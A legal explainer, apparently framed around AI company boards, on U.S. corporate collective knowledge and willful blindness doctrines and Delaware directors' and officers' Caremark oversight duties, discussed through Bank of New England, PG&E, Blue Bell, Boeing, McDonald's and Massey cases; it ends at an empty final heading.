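# Corporate Knowledge and Board Oversight Duties: Can AI Company Boards Avoid Safety Information?

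## When does a company know what its employees know?

In United States law, a company can be guilty of a crime because of what it knew. Its leaders can also be personally liable because of what they knew, but courts decide that under different rules. The difference matters most when only lower-level employees know something important, such as when safety staff at an AI company learn of a serious danger in a product and nobody tells the board. Federal criminal law has rules for deciding what the company itself knew. The corporate law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, has rules about what a company's leaders must try to find out.

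### The company and the people who run it

A company is a legal person, so it can own property, sign contracts, sue and stand trial. It cannot be imprisoned, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2020) remarked of a convicted gas utility. Stockholders own the company and elect its directors, who form the board. The board appoints officers, such as the chief executive, to run the business day to day. Directors and officers owe the company fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to act with care and to put the company's interests ahead of their own. A director who breaches these duties may have to compensate the company personally. Boards seldom sue their own members, so stockholders can sometimes bring a derivative suit on the company's behalf, usually against its directors or officers.

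One safety failure can therefore lead to two separate cases. Prosecutors or injured people may bring a case against the company, in which the court asks what the company knew. Stockholders may also sue the directors, but a win against the company is not enough to win that case, because the court examines the individual directors' conduct and state of mind.

Because a company has no mind of its own, courts treat what an employee does or knows at work as the act or knowledge of the company, a rule called imputation. The Supreme Court accepted this rule for criminal cases in 1909, in a prosecution of the New York Central railroad. The employee must be acting within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company, but *Functional Corporate Knowledge* (Diamantis, 2019) shows how far judges have loosened both conditions. An employee of any rank can make the company guilty, even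 while disobeying explicit instructions.

Ordinary imputation has a gap because it works one employee at a time. Prosecutors must find a single person who had the entire guilty state of mind. Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026), in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics*, give the example of an employee A who certifies to a government agency that the company has no conflict of interest with a contractor, and an employee B who knows of a conflict but does not know about the certificate. The company has made a false statement to the government, although neither employee has lied.

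### Thirty-one withdrawals

One answer is the collective knowledge doctrine, which holds that a company knows the sum of what its employees know, even if no one employee knows all of it. Its best-known statement is in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a case about bank paperwork. Judge Bownes, writing for the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, upheld the bank's conviction on 31 felony counts.

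Treasury regulations required banks to file a report within fifteen days of any cash transaction above $10,000. Willfully failing to file was a felony if it was part of a pattern involving more than $100,000 in twelve months. On 31 occasions between May 1983 and July 1984, a regular customer, James McDonough, went to the bank's Prudential Branch and handed one teller between two and four checks, each for less than $10,000. Each time, the teller gave him a single cash payment of more than $10,000. The bank reported none of these transactions until May 1985, after it received a grand jury subpoena.

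The bank argued that it had no fair warning that withdrawals split over several checks were reportable. Bownes readily rejected this argument, since the regulations defined a transaction by the physical transfer of currency, and each visit involved one transfer. The bank's state of mind was a harder question. Willfulness required proof that the bank knew of the reporting duty and specifically intended to violate it.

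The trial judge gave the jury two ways to find that the bank knew withdrawals like McDonough's were reportable. The bank knew it if any one employee learned it in the course of the job. The jury could also add employees' knowledge together, because the bank's knowledge was "the totality of what all of the employees know" at work. If three employees each knew a different part of the reporting requirement, the bank would know all of it. The jury was combining knowledge of the rule. The facts of each withdrawal didn't need to be combined, because a single teller saw it from beginning to end.

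The judge dealt with willfulness separately. The jury could find that an employee had willfully failed to file, or it could find "flagrant organizational indifference" by the bank as a whole. To assess indifference, she told the jurors to consider the bank's efforts to inform its staff of the law, check that they complied, and carry out its own stated policies.

On appeal, the bank argued that the instruction on knowledge let a jury convict it for negligently running a poor communications network. Bownes called the instruction "not only proper but necessary" because corporations divide their operations, and knowledge of them, into small parts. A company organized that way could not claim innocence because no one person had put the information together.

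Bownes then reviewed the substantial evidence of willfulness. A former teller testified that the head teller, Patricia Murphy, knew the withdrawals were reportable and once deliberately did not file a report because McDonough was "a good customer". Staff speculated that McDonough was a bookmaker. In May 1983, all branch managers and head tellers had received a memo with instructions to report multiple transactions totaling more than $10,000 in a day. Another memo, written after an internal investigation, contained the conclusion that whoever managed the branch "would have to have known that something strange was going on". Bownes held that the jury could find flagrant indifference in the staff's failure even to ask whether the withdrawals were reportable.

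Nyquist and colleagues infer from Murphy's role that ordinary imputation would have been enough to convict the bank, and that the famous instruction had little effect on the result. They may be right, but the same jury acquitted Murphy and a second head teller of aiding and abetting the failures to report. The jurors may instead have convicted the bank for organizational indifference, and a general verdict does not show which basis they used. Either way, pooled knowledge alone was not enough, because the government also had to prove willfulness.

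### Pooled facts and missing intent

Commentators disagree about how many courts have followed the First Circuit. Elliott writes in *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* that most federal circuits have adopted the doctrine but rarely use it. Diamantis writes that most circuits apply ordinary imputation, and that only one court has unambiguously endorsed collective knowledge in criminal law since 1987. Part of the disagreement is probably over whether a favorable passing remark counts as adoption. Nyquist and colleagues surveyed the cases and found the doctrine "sporadically" in the decisions, which is closer to Diamantis's view.

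Courts that accept pooling mostly confine it to facts. In a 1990 case against LBS Bank, a federal trial court in Pennsylvania agreed that employees' knowledge can be pooled but held that "specific intent cannot be aggregated similarly". Massachusetts appeals judges likewise allow pooling for crimes that require only knowledge, but not for crimes that require intent or recklessness. In 2022 they relied on pooling to find probable cause that a maintenance company had knowingly violated a labor trafficking law. The distinction makes sense because employees who each know part of a fact can together know all of it, but an intention to break the law has to be formed by a person and can't be assembled from employees who never formed it.

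A safety prosecution of Pacific Gas and Electric, the California utility, tested whether a company's willfulness can be found in its employees' collective actions. In September 2010 one of the company's gas pipelines exploded in San Bruno, killing eight people and injuring 58. Prosecutors charged the company with 27 counts of knowingly and willfully violating pipeline safety standards and one count of obstructing the accident investigation. The company asked Judge Thelton Henderson to dismiss the indictment because a prosecutor had told the grand jury that it could find willfulness in the actions of all the employees taken together. Henderson refused in December 2015. According to Nyquist and colleagues, he reasoned that the prosecutor had not asked the grand jury to combine innocent pieces of information to establish guilt, and that it could consider whether employees had known of a legal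 duty and disregarded it.

In August 2016 a jury convicted the utility on five safety counts and the obstruction count. According to the Department of Justice, the evidence showed that the company knew its pipeline records were inaccurate or incomplete and willfully failed to address the problem. Accounts of the legal basis conflict. Law Journal Newsletters' *Utility Company Convicted for Regulatory Violations Based on Corporate Collective Knowledge* (2016) reported that the government had won without proving that any particular employee had a guilty mind. Solow, a former head of the Justice Department's environmental crimes section, went further in *What Does A Corporation Have to "Know" To Be Criminally Prosecuted?*, calling it the first adjudicated case in decades to rest a willful crime on "collective intent". But Nyquist and colleagues, who cite the final jury instruction, report that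 Henderson let the jury find willfulness only if a particular employee had acted willfully. Under their account, which is better supported, the case is much less radical than its reputation suggests.

Some courts will not pool even employees' knowledge. Science Applications International Corporation advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on recycling and releasing radioactively contaminated materials, under contracts that forbade conflicts of interest. It also had business relationships with companies involved in that recycling. The government sued under the False Claims Act, a civil statute against defrauding the government. The trial judge told the jury to combine the knowledge of all employees into "one collective pool of information", and the government won about $6.5 million in penalties and tripled damages.

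The D.C. Circuit (2010) vacated that part of the judgment because the instruction let jurors find that the company had acted knowingly even if they believed that no individual knew of both the contract and the conflicting relationships, and that the company had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts. That would amount to liability for negligence. The court distinguished *Bank of New England* because the wrongful intent in that case had depended on specific employees, and because the False Claims Act already addresses compartmentalized information. Congress defined knowledge under the Act to include deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard, with "ostrich-like" corporate officers in mind. If a contractor's structure kept it from learning that its claims were false, a plaintiff can offer that structure as evidence of either. A company can therefore still be liable when its information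 is siloed, but the D.C. Circuit required proof that somebody was culpable for the silo, or at least reckless about it.

### Choosing not to find out

The law can treat willful blindness as knowledge. Under the test the Supreme Court set out in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, a defendant is willfully blind if they subjectively believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The justices meant this to be narrower than recklessness. A manager who should have suspected something but didn't does not meet the first requirement, and one who suspected something but never got round to asking may well not meet the second.

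According to Elliott, Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein argued in 1997 that *Bank of New England* was really a willful blindness case. In their reading, the courts in that case and its predecessors assumed the corporation was willfully blind before pooling what its employees knew. They called the unlimited version of collective knowledge "a frightening bedtime story". The trial record gives them some support. The judge told the jury to consider whether the bank as an organization "consciously avoided learning about" the reporting rules, and some employees suspected McDonough but did not inquire.

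Elliott objects that the theory contradicts itself. In collective knowledge cases the employees already have the information, so a company treated as one mind would have to know something and avoid knowing it at the same time. (He also wrongly describes McDonough as using different tellers for each small transaction in the bank's case.) The contradiction disappears if a person, rather than the company, is the one avoiding the knowledge. Solow takes that view, arguing that if an employee deliberately arranges the company so that it cannot detect a violation, prosecutors can charge the company with that employee's act.

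Diamantis doubts that willful blindness extends this far. In his example, modeled on the pipeline case, back-office staff know the safety standards, field staff know how the pipeline is running, and an executive worried about criminal liability cuts off communication between them. The executive has kept other people ignorant, whereas willful blindness requires avoiding knowledge oneself. The wording of *Global-Tech* supports Diamantis. An executive who already strongly suspects a particular violation and cuts off communication to avoid confirming it would meet the test, but one who merely prefers that departments not share information, with no particular violation in mind, probably would not.

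Diamantis's alternative starts from a distinction between information and knowledge. Someone given the figures $1.61, $2.37 and $0.96 has all the information needed to tell whether the total reaches five dollars, but does not know that it falls short until they add them up. Ordinary imputation rewards companies for not putting information together, since the less any one employee knows, the harder the company is to convict. Unlimited pooling treats the company as having drawn every inference from its employees' information, which pushes companies into wasteful compliance spending. Diamantis would have judges ask how much effort the company would have needed to gather and process the information, and how obvious the inference was, judged by what similar companies do with similar information. The less effort needed and the more obvious the inference, the readier a court should be to find that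 the company knew. This proposal to judges would remove the reward for staying ignorant, but it is not existing law, and it would bring in something close to a negligence standard, which the D.C. Circuit refused to do.

Federal prosecutors have lately been moving away from pooling employees' knowledge. In December 2025 Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche and Matthew Galeotti, then head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, said that prosecutors should generally pursue a company only when they also have the evidence to charge an individual whose conduct they can impute to it. Galeotti specifically said the department did not want to punish diffuse knowledge within an organization. Nyquist and colleagues, of the law firm Covington & Burling, welcome this for corporate defendants but advise them not to relax, because Galeotti allowed for exceptions, a later administration may still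 have time to bring charges, and state prosecutors need not follow federal policy. They also warn that the department may treat information silos as intentional.

Even in its broadest form, the collective knowledge doctrine imputes employees' knowledge to the company, not to its directors. A court could treat an AI developer as knowing everything its safety staff knew, and fine it, even if every director truthfully testified to having heard nothing. The stockholders would bear the cost of the fine. To recover any of it from a director, they would have to prove something about that director's own conduct and state of mind. They most often try to do so through the duty of oversight, which requires directors to make a good-faith effort to set up and then monitor a system that reports serious risks to the board.

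## What must directors do to learn about safety risks?

For decades, Delaware directors had some reason to think they did not have to look for wrongdoing. In 1963 the Delaware Supreme Court cleared the directors of Allis-Chalmers, a manufacturer whose employees had broken antitrust law without the board's knowledge. The court wrote that directors had no duty to operate "a corporate system of espionage" to uncover wrongdoing unless they had cause for suspicion. A cautious director could conclude from this that it was safer not to hear about possible wrongdoing.

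### The duty to try

Allen (1996), in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*, rejected that reading. He was then chief judge of the Delaware Court of Chancery, the trial court that hears disputes over directors' duties. Caremark, a health care company, paid doctors for consulting and research, and some of those doctors referred patients to it. Federal law forbids providers to pay for referrals of Medicare or Medicaid patients. Caremark pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid about $250 million to the government and private insurers. Stockholders brought a derivative suit to recover the money from the directors.

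When the case reached the chancellor, the two sides had already agreed to settle it for promises about compliance, including a new board committee that would meet at least four times a year. He only had to decide whether these promises were a fair exchange for giving up the claims. To do that, he had to estimate how strong the claims were, with nobody in court to argue against the settlement.

Allen doubted that the Supreme Court would still excuse directors from ensuring that a reporting system existed. The court had taken the board's role more seriously in recent takeover rulings, and a board cannot supervise a company without timely information. Federal sentencing guidelines issued in 1991 had also raised the penalties for corporate crime and rewarded companies with compliance programs. He concluded that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has an information and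 reporting system they consider adequate. He left the level of detail to their business judgment and accepted that no system would catch everything.

Allen set a much higher bar for holding directors liable. Only "a sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, such as making no attempt to set up a reporting system, would show the lack of good faith that liability required. He thought a demanding test was probably good for stockholders because it made qualified people more willing to serve on boards. The evidence against Caremark's directors fell far short of it. Experts had told them that the contracts with doctors were contestable but lawful, and the company had an internal audit plan, an ethics manual and a confidential hotline. Allen called the claims "extremely weak" and approved the settlement.

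### Carelessness and bad faith

The *Caremark* opinion treated oversight as part of the duty of care. Delaware lets a company put a clause in its charter, or founding document, that protects directors from paying damages for breaching that duty. *Directors' Monetary Liability for Actions or Omissions Not in Good Faith* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2009) explains that the protection covers even gross negligence. Caremark's charter had such a clause, and its directors said it would have defeated the suit. If oversight were only part of the duty of care, directors with this protection could neglect it without risking their own money.

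In *Stone v. Ritter*, the Delaware Supreme Court placed oversight under the duty of loyalty (Holland, 2006). It reasoned that directors who consciously disregard a known duty are not acting in good faith and are therefore disloyal to the company. A charter clause cannot excuse disloyalty or bad faith.

He also established the two kinds of claim that stockholders can bring. In a reporting-system claim, or *Caremark*'s first prong, they allege that the directors "utterly failed to implement any reporting or information system or controls". In a red-flag claim, the second prong, they allege that the directors had a system but consciously failed to monitor it, typically by ignoring warnings that reached them.

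Moving oversight claims to the duty of loyalty made them harder to prove. Under either prong, stockholders must show that the directors knew they were not doing their duty. Taken literally, this requirement would protect a director so inattentive that the duty never crossed their mind. Judges have since reduced this problem by inferring knowledge from how complete the failure was.

AmSouth, the Alabama banking company in *Stone*, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because its employees failed to report suspicious transactions. At least one employee had suspected a customer of running an illegal scheme, much as staff had at the Bank of New England. A Treasury bureau found that AmSouth's compliance program "lacked adequate board and management oversight". The directors still won the case. A report by the consulting firm KPMG described a compliance department of nineteen people, whose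 head briefed the board every year, and a board committee that oversaw the program quarterly. The stockholders conceded that no red flags had reached the board, and Holland wrote that the stockholders were trying to equate "a bad outcome with bad faith". Directors who sincerely try to set up a reporting system can therefore be protected even if it fails and the company pays large fines.

### Suing without the board's permission

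A claim for harm to a company belongs to the company, so its board normally decides whether to sue. Stockholders who want to bring the claim themselves must either ask the board to sue and show that it wrongly refused, or establish demand futility, meaning that the board could not judge the claim impartially. A director cannot be impartial if they face a substantial likelihood of personal liability or are too close to someone the company might sue. Stockholders in these cases had to show that a majority of the board could not be impartial.

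Stockholders must make their case in the complaint, with specific facts, before they can question witnesses or use the court's powers to obtain evidence. The judge assumes that those facts are true and draws reasonable inferences in the stockholders' favor, but disregards general accusations. In an oversight case, this early test largely decides whether the suit has any value. If most directors probably face liability, the suit can go ahead. Otherwise the board keeps control of the claim.

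Before they sue, stockholders therefore need evidence of what happened in the boardroom. They can get some of it under section 220 of Delaware's corporation statute, which lets them inspect company records for a proper purpose. In March 2025 the state legislature largely limited this right to formal records, such as minutes and materials given to the board, so stockholders will now find it harder to get directors' emails.

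### What Blue Bell's board did not discuss

The court based its decision in the next important case on board minutes. Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream maker, recalled all its products in 2015 after the bacterium listeria contaminated them. Three people died. The company closed its plants, laid off more than a third of its workers and ran so short of cash that it accepted an investment that diluted its stockholders' shares.

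A stockholder inspected Blue Bell's records and sued. The company's managers had received five positive listeria tests in 2013 and ten in 2014. The minutes of the board's 2014 meetings did not mention these results. Their only reference to food safety was an executive's remark in September that a recent outside sanitation audit "went well". On February 13, 2015, the company learned that Texas health officials had also found listeria in its samples. The board met six days later and, according to the complaint, did not discuss the finding. Directors first discussed listeria on February 25, two days after a limited recall, and then left the response to management.

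The Court of Chancery dismissed the case. Blue Bell had a sanitation manual, paid an outside laboratory to test for contamination and underwent government inspections, and its executives regularly briefed the board on operations. The trial judge thought the stockholder was really complaining about how well these controls had worked, which is not a basis for a *Caremark* claim.

In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Strine (2019) reversed that decision for the Delaware Supreme Court. He explained that the manuals, tests and inspections were management's compliance work and did not show that the board had its own system for monitoring food safety. No board committee dealt with the subject, the board set aside no regular time for it, and no rule required managers to report on it. The briefings on operations were not enough, because managers discuss operations at almost every board meeting of every company.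 If such briefings were enough, Strine wrote, *Caremark* "would be a chimera". Neither AmSouth's nor Blue Bell's directors knew what their employees knew, but AmSouth's had arranged for somebody to tell them about problems.

In the opinion, Strine called food safety "essential and mission critical" for Blue Bell. A mission-critical risk is one so central to the company's business that courts expect the board itself to monitor it. Strine did not offer a general test, but his reasons suggest one. Blue Bell made essentially one product, customers would buy it only if they trusted it was safe, and food safety was the company's most important legal obligation. Directors have wide discretion over how to monitor such a risk. They can use a committee, scheduled reports or outside experts, but they cannot let managers decide whether the board hears about it.

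### Boeing's board and the 737 MAX

Two years later Boeing, a much larger company, faced the same kind of claim. Its 737 MAX had bigger engines than the previous model, and their position tended to tilt the plane's nose up. To correct this, engineers added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. If that sensor failed, the software could force the plane into a dive. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157.

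Zurn (2021) ruled in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* that most of the stockholders' case against the directors could proceed. The stockholders had obtained more than 630,000 pages of company records, and Zurn held it reasonable to infer that if information helpful to the directors was missing from those records, it did not exist. A company has good reason to hand over minutes that show its directors discussing safety. If it produces none, a judge can infer that they did not discuss it, although the directors may still offer evidence to the contrary at trial. Keeping thin minutes to avoid leaving evidence can therefore help a case against the directors proceed.

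The records contained little that helped the directors. None of the Boeing board's five standing committees was responsible for airplane safety. The Audit Committee handled risk in general but concentrated on finances, and it never discussed the safety of the 737 MAX during the plane's development. According to three people present when the board approved the plane in August 2011, no director asked whether bigger engines would affect safety. Managers' regular reports covered production, sales and competitors.

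Boeing had an internal body for safety problems called the Safety Review Board. Despite its name, it had no link to the directors, and mid-level managers handled the concerns that employees raised with it. In the summer of 2018, a manager at the 737 MAX factory warned the head of the 737 program about safety and admitted being "hesitant about putting my family on a Boeing airplane". Some complaints like this reached senior managers, but none reached the board of directors. Imputation could attribute what those managers knew to Boeing, but not to its directors.

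Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, first wrote to the board about the Lion Air crash on November 5, a week after it happened. His half-page email did not mention the MCAS software and assured the directors that the fleet was safe. On November 12, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Boeing had withheld information about MCAS from airlines and pilots. Muilenburg told the board that the article was "categorically false". The directors' first call about the crash, on November 23, was optional, and nobody took minutes.

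By then the Federal Aviation Administration had estimated that without a software fix the existing fleet would average one fatal crash every two to three years, and Boeing's own analysis had reached a similar conclusion. At the December board meeting, the directors spent five minutes on a legal memo that covered the crash among other matters. In February they formally decided to delay their own investigation, in most circumstances until regulators had finished theirs. The Ethiopian Airlines crash followed two weeks later. In April the board created its first committee on airplane safety.

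The reporting-system claim survived because the facts closely resembled Blue Bell's. Boeing's directors argued that they had overseen safety by following the government's certification of the plane. Zurn answered that they had followed it to track schedules and revenue. She also found direct evidence that they knew their oversight was inadequate. Five days after the second crash, Arthur Collins, a director, proposed devoting a whole board meeting to quality. He reminded David Calhoun, the lead director, that every board meeting had begun with product safety at Medtronic, a medical device company where both had been directors. Calhoun later told newspapers, falsely, that Boeing's board had met "very, very quickly" after the Lion Air crash and had considered grounding the plane.

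Some of this evidence is weaker than the court suggested. Collins made his proposal after two crashes, so it may show only what he had learned from them. The Medtronic practice is stronger evidence because it predated the crashes, but it shows what two directors knew, not the whole board. The inference from years of silence on safety seems to support the claim better.

Red-flag claims normally assume that a reporting system brought a warning to the board, but the stockholders brought one while also saying that Boeing had no such system. Zurn did not decide whether they could argue both. The directors insisted that they had extensive reporting systems. Even if they did, she reasoned, they had ignored the Lion Air crash, which was so widely reported that they needed no internal system to learn of it. They had accepted Muilenburg's reassurances without testing them, treated the crash as a publicity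 and litigation problem, and put off an investigation. She concluded that the board "was aware or should have been aware" that its response fell short. "Should have been aware" sounds like negligence, which is not enough for liability under Holland's test, so a later court could reasonably demand more.

Strine and Zurn both assumed that the stockholders' specific allegations were true and decided only that the suits could continue. Neither found any director liable. Boeing's directors settled before trial, in November 2021, for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to the company. Boeing also agreed to add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, and to appoint an ombudsperson to hear concerns from employees doing certification work. The payment was large for a suit of this kind, but it was only about one percent of what the crisis had cost Boeing, which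 the company estimated in 2020 at more than $22 billion.

### Officers who keep warnings to themselves

The Boeing stockholders also sued the company's officers, who were much closer to the safety problems, but that claim failed. The officers argued that Delaware did not recognize oversight claims against them. Zurn did not need to decide that question because the stockholders had not established demand futility for this claim. They had explained why the directors could not be impartial about suing themselves, but not why the directors could not be impartial about suing the officers.

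Blue Bell's stockholder had cleared this hurdle by a single director. The chief executive belonged to the Kruse family, which had long run the company, and the stockholder needed to cast doubt on the impartiality of directors holding eight of the board's fifteen votes. The trial judge counted seven such votes. Strine added the vote of W.J. Rankin, a former finance chief who owed his career to the family. The Kruses had also led a campaign that raised more than $450,000 to name a college building after him. Rankin's vote brought the total to eight, so the claims against the executives could proceed too.

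Laster (2023), in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation*, answered the question that the Boeing ruling had left open by holding that officers, like directors, owe a duty of oversight, but only within their own areas of responsibility. Stockholders had accused David Fairhurst, McDonald's former head of human resources, of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. Officers must make a good-faith effort to gather information about their areas and report red flags to more senior officers or the board. A chief executive's area is presumably the whole company. Directors depend on officers for most of what they learn, so their own duty would achieve little if officers could lawfully withhold warnings.

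The officers' duty can be hard for stockholders to enforce. Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald's Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023) reports that the court dismissed the suit on March 1, 2023, five weeks after the ruling on officers, finding that the stockholders had failed to state an oversight claim against the directors. Duane Morris' *Demand Futility Saves McDonald's Former Executive* (2023) recounts that the claim against Fairhurst then failed too, because the stockholders could not show that the board was unable to decide impartially whether to sue him. An officer who hides a danger from an otherwise diligent board has breached a duty to the company, but that board will usually decide whether the company sues.

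## When does a warning that reaches the board make directors liable?

On January 5, 2024, a door plug, a panel covering an unused exit, blew off a Boeing 737 MAX as it climbed after leaving Portland, Oregon. The plane landed safely, and eight people had minor injuries. Stockholders brought a derivative suit, which went to the judge who had heard the case over the 737 MAX crashes. She had let that case proceed in 2021 largely because the board seemed to have no system of its own for monitoring safety. By 2024 the board was constantly receiving safety reports, and the stockholders accused the directors of ignoring them. The judge dismissed the new case on August 13, 2026, in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026).

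### Boeing's board after the crashes

The plane's fuselage had come from a supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, with defective rivets. To repair them, workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, removed the four bolts that held the door plug in place. They replaced the rivets but not the bolts, closed the plug without a quality inspection and made no record of what they had removed. Nobody on the job had experience with door plugs. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) later alleged 97 instances of noncompliance with its rules. The Justice Department concluded that Boeing had breached a 2021 agreement in which prosecutors deferred a criminal charge connected with the crashes.

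The board's work had changed a great deal since the crashes. Directors now discussed airplane safety at every board meeting. An Aerospace Safety Committee of independent directors with relevant expertise met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. Managers gave it regular reports on safety risks, recent incidents and repairs to defective work. The committee met within a day of the blowout, whereas the directors had waited more than three weeks before holding their first call about the Lion Air crash in 2018.

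With this much reporting, the stockholders brought a red-flag claim rather than a reporting-system claim. Their complaint had 95 pages of allegations drawn from three years of those presentations and updates, and they argued that almost every update on manufacturing risks was a red flag.

### Which flags are red

A red-flag claim requires bad faith, so a poor or even grossly negligent response to a warning is not enough. Zurn held that a red flag must show that the company is breaking the law or heading for a disaster, and make the need to act so obvious that a director who ignores it is consciously neglecting a duty. The law firm Debevoise, in *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026), reads the opinion as also requiring that the warning reach the directors and be closely connected to the harm that follows.

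Many of the warnings did not support liability because they concerned business risk, not legal risk. Directors had heard that Boeing's workforce was inexperienced after pandemic layoffs, that Spirit was delivering defective parts and that workers were doing some jobs out of sequence. Zurn distinguished the two kinds of risk by quoting a 2023 ruling: "Business risks are shades of gray; legal compliance risks are black and white." Delaware judges give directors wide freedom over business risk because such decisions rarely have one right answer and a judge who already knows the outcome is poorly placed to review them. Directors have no similar freedom to decide whether the company obeys the law.

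The line is harder to draw in a factory. The bolts went missing when inexperienced workers repaired a defective Spirit fuselage, and the resulting failures of inspection and record-keeping were matters for the regulator. Some of the warnings closest to the cause of the accident therefore counted least toward director liability.

The distinction mattered in an earlier case against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose systems were hacked. The judge accepted that cybersecurity was a mission-critical risk but dismissed the claim in 2022, partly because the company itself had broken no law. He could imagine an extreme case in which directors were liable over a business risk, but no Delaware judge had yet decided one. Shapira (2025), in *Conceptualizing Caremark*, thinks warnings of an imminent catastrophe for a company's reputation might one day qualify. The Boeing opinion does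 not settle whether a business risk can be enough. Its test covers a company "otherwise headed for a corporate trauma", but Zurn also cited a 2024 ruling under which the ignored risks must be violations of law.

Other warnings had not really reached the board. The FAA requires Boeing to keep records when workers remove parts from a plane. Two annual compliance reports told the board's audit committee that the agency had sent Boeing letters of investigation and notices of formal action, but the stockholders did not allege that the directors knew what the letters and notices were about. They relied on a later plea agreement, which mentioned FAA actions over Boeing's policy on removals. Zurn refused to infer from that agreement what the directors had known when they received the reports. This is the least satisfying part of her reasoning. The workers who took out the bolts left no removal record,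 and a director who reads that a regulator has opened investigations could ask what they concern. Failing to ask may be careless, but she evidently did not think it was enough to suggest bad faith.

Directors had also received reports about debris left inside planes, unapproved parts, poor control of tools and retaliation against employees who carry out certification work for the FAA. The stockholders did not allege that any of these problems had contributed to the blowout. That omission defeated their claim, because the directors' failure to act must have helped cause the loss the stockholders want to recover.

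The number of warnings did not help the stockholders either. Shapira had found signs in earlier cases that many yellow flags can add up to a red one. In opioid suits against Walmart and the drug distributor AmerisourceBergen, judges had described an "avalanche" and a "torrent" of warnings. But the dozens of opioid enforcement actions all pointed to one problem, while Boeing's reports covered seven subjects. Zurn agreed with the directors' lawyers that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is". She feared that the stockholders' theory would make thorough reporting evidence of disloyalty.

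### A problem that managers kept failing to fix

The warning about stamping was the hardest to explain away. Boeing's workers stamp a record to certify that they have completed a manufacturing step, and the company relies on those records to certify that its planes are fit to fly. Some workers were stamping steps incorrectly, which was a legal risk that the directors knew about.

In 2022, managers told the safety committee about allegations of improper stamping and two plans to correct it. That year's compliance report described a study of the causes, new mandatory training and simpler instructions. A year later, managers reported that noncompliance had remained "steady" from 2021 through 2023 and that their efforts had not yet meaningfully reduced it. They thought employees' confusion about the process caused much of the noncompliance, and they had increased training again.

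Zurn did not consider this a red flag. She thought the directors had learned of a continuing risk that managers were "iteratively addressing", and that nothing in the reports indicated that the board itself had to step in. Delaware judges presume that directors respond to warnings in good faith. A director who hears that managers have identified a cause and are trying another remedy can honestly believe that the managers are dealing with the problem, and a director who believes this is not acting in bad faith, even if the remedy fails.

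She did not say how long a failing remedy can protect the board. Before the ruling, Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Faces Boeing Again in 'Repeat Offender' Suit* (2026) described the stockholders' theory that a company's second failure, after it has promised reforms, should expose directors to stiffer liability. Debevoise concludes from the decision that repeated safety concerns do not lower the standard of bad faith, at least where the underlying risks differ, as they did at Boeing, where the crashes involved software design and the blowout involved manufacturing.

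Lawyers at Fried Frank think the court has become less receptive to oversight claims. *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* (Yim, Cohen and Weiden) contrasts the ruling with *Brewer v. Turner*, a 2025 case about Regions Bank. Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick let an oversight claim proceed there because the directors had allegedly taken a year and a half to end illegal practices while the bank worked out how to replace the lost revenue. She also accepted that a complaint from a disgruntled former executive could be a red flag, and that several weaker warnings could together amount to one.

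The outcomes of the two cases are easier to reconcile than the tone of the two opinions. Boeing's managers tried to stop the improper stamping and failed, while Regions' directors allegedly chose to let illegal conduct continue because it was profitable. Yim and colleagues call that choice a critical difference. Directors can apparently avoid liability even when attempts to correct a problem fail for years, but a much shorter delay puts them at risk if the records suggest they delayed for money.

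AirlineGeeks' *Court Throws Out Lawsuit Over 737 MAX Door Plug Blowout* reported that it was not immediately clear whether the pension funds that had sued could appeal the Boeing decision. Any appeal would go to the Delaware Supreme Court, which Zurn had recently joined when she ruled.

### Choosing to break the law

Directors get no protection when they decide to make money by breaking the law. The leading example is *In re Massey Energy Company Derivative and Class Action Litigation* (Strine, 2011). Massey was a coal company whose Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia exploded in April 2010, killing 29 miners. It had already pleaded guilty to criminal charges over a fire that killed two others. In 2009 federal inspectors issued 10,653 citations and orders against it for safety violations. Its chief executive, Don Blankenship, had once told mine superintendents to ignore requests to do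 anything except "run coal", including building structures used for ventilation. He later wrote that he had not meant to put profits ahead of safety. In public he ridiculed the idea that politicians cared more about miners' safety than the company did.

Like Boeing's board, Massey's had set up a safety committee to settle an earlier stockholder suit. That committee had to report every quarter, and the directors could also point to figures that put Massey's rate of violations near the industry average. Strine nevertheless thought the stockholders had plausibly alleged that the directors were going "through the motions". Violations kept rising, managers kept fighting the regulator, and the board left Blankenship in charge. "Delaware law does not charter law breakers," Strine wrote. Directors who knowingly have a company break the law for profit are disloyal to it, even if they expect the fines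 to be smaller than the profit.

Boeing's stockholders made a similar argument about production targets, which they said the company could not meet safely or lawfully. Zurn answered that they had not alleged that the targets themselves were illegal, and that their own complaint showed managers postponing them. For example, Boeing had planned to build 38 of the planes a month by the end of 2022, but moved the date to mid-2023. A company determined to put output ahead of the law would be less likely to postpone a target, though managers also have to postpone a target when they miss it.

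*Massey* is stronger evidence of what stockholders must allege than of what they can prove. Strine was deciding whether to block the company's sale, and he only predicted that the oversight claims would survive a motion to dismiss. He called their fate at trial "difficult to predict". According to Potter Anderson's *In re Massey Energy Co. Derivative and Class Action Litig* (2017), the court dismissed the claims before trial because the stockholders had lost the right to sue on Massey's behalf when the sale closed.

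### Do directors gain by seeing less?

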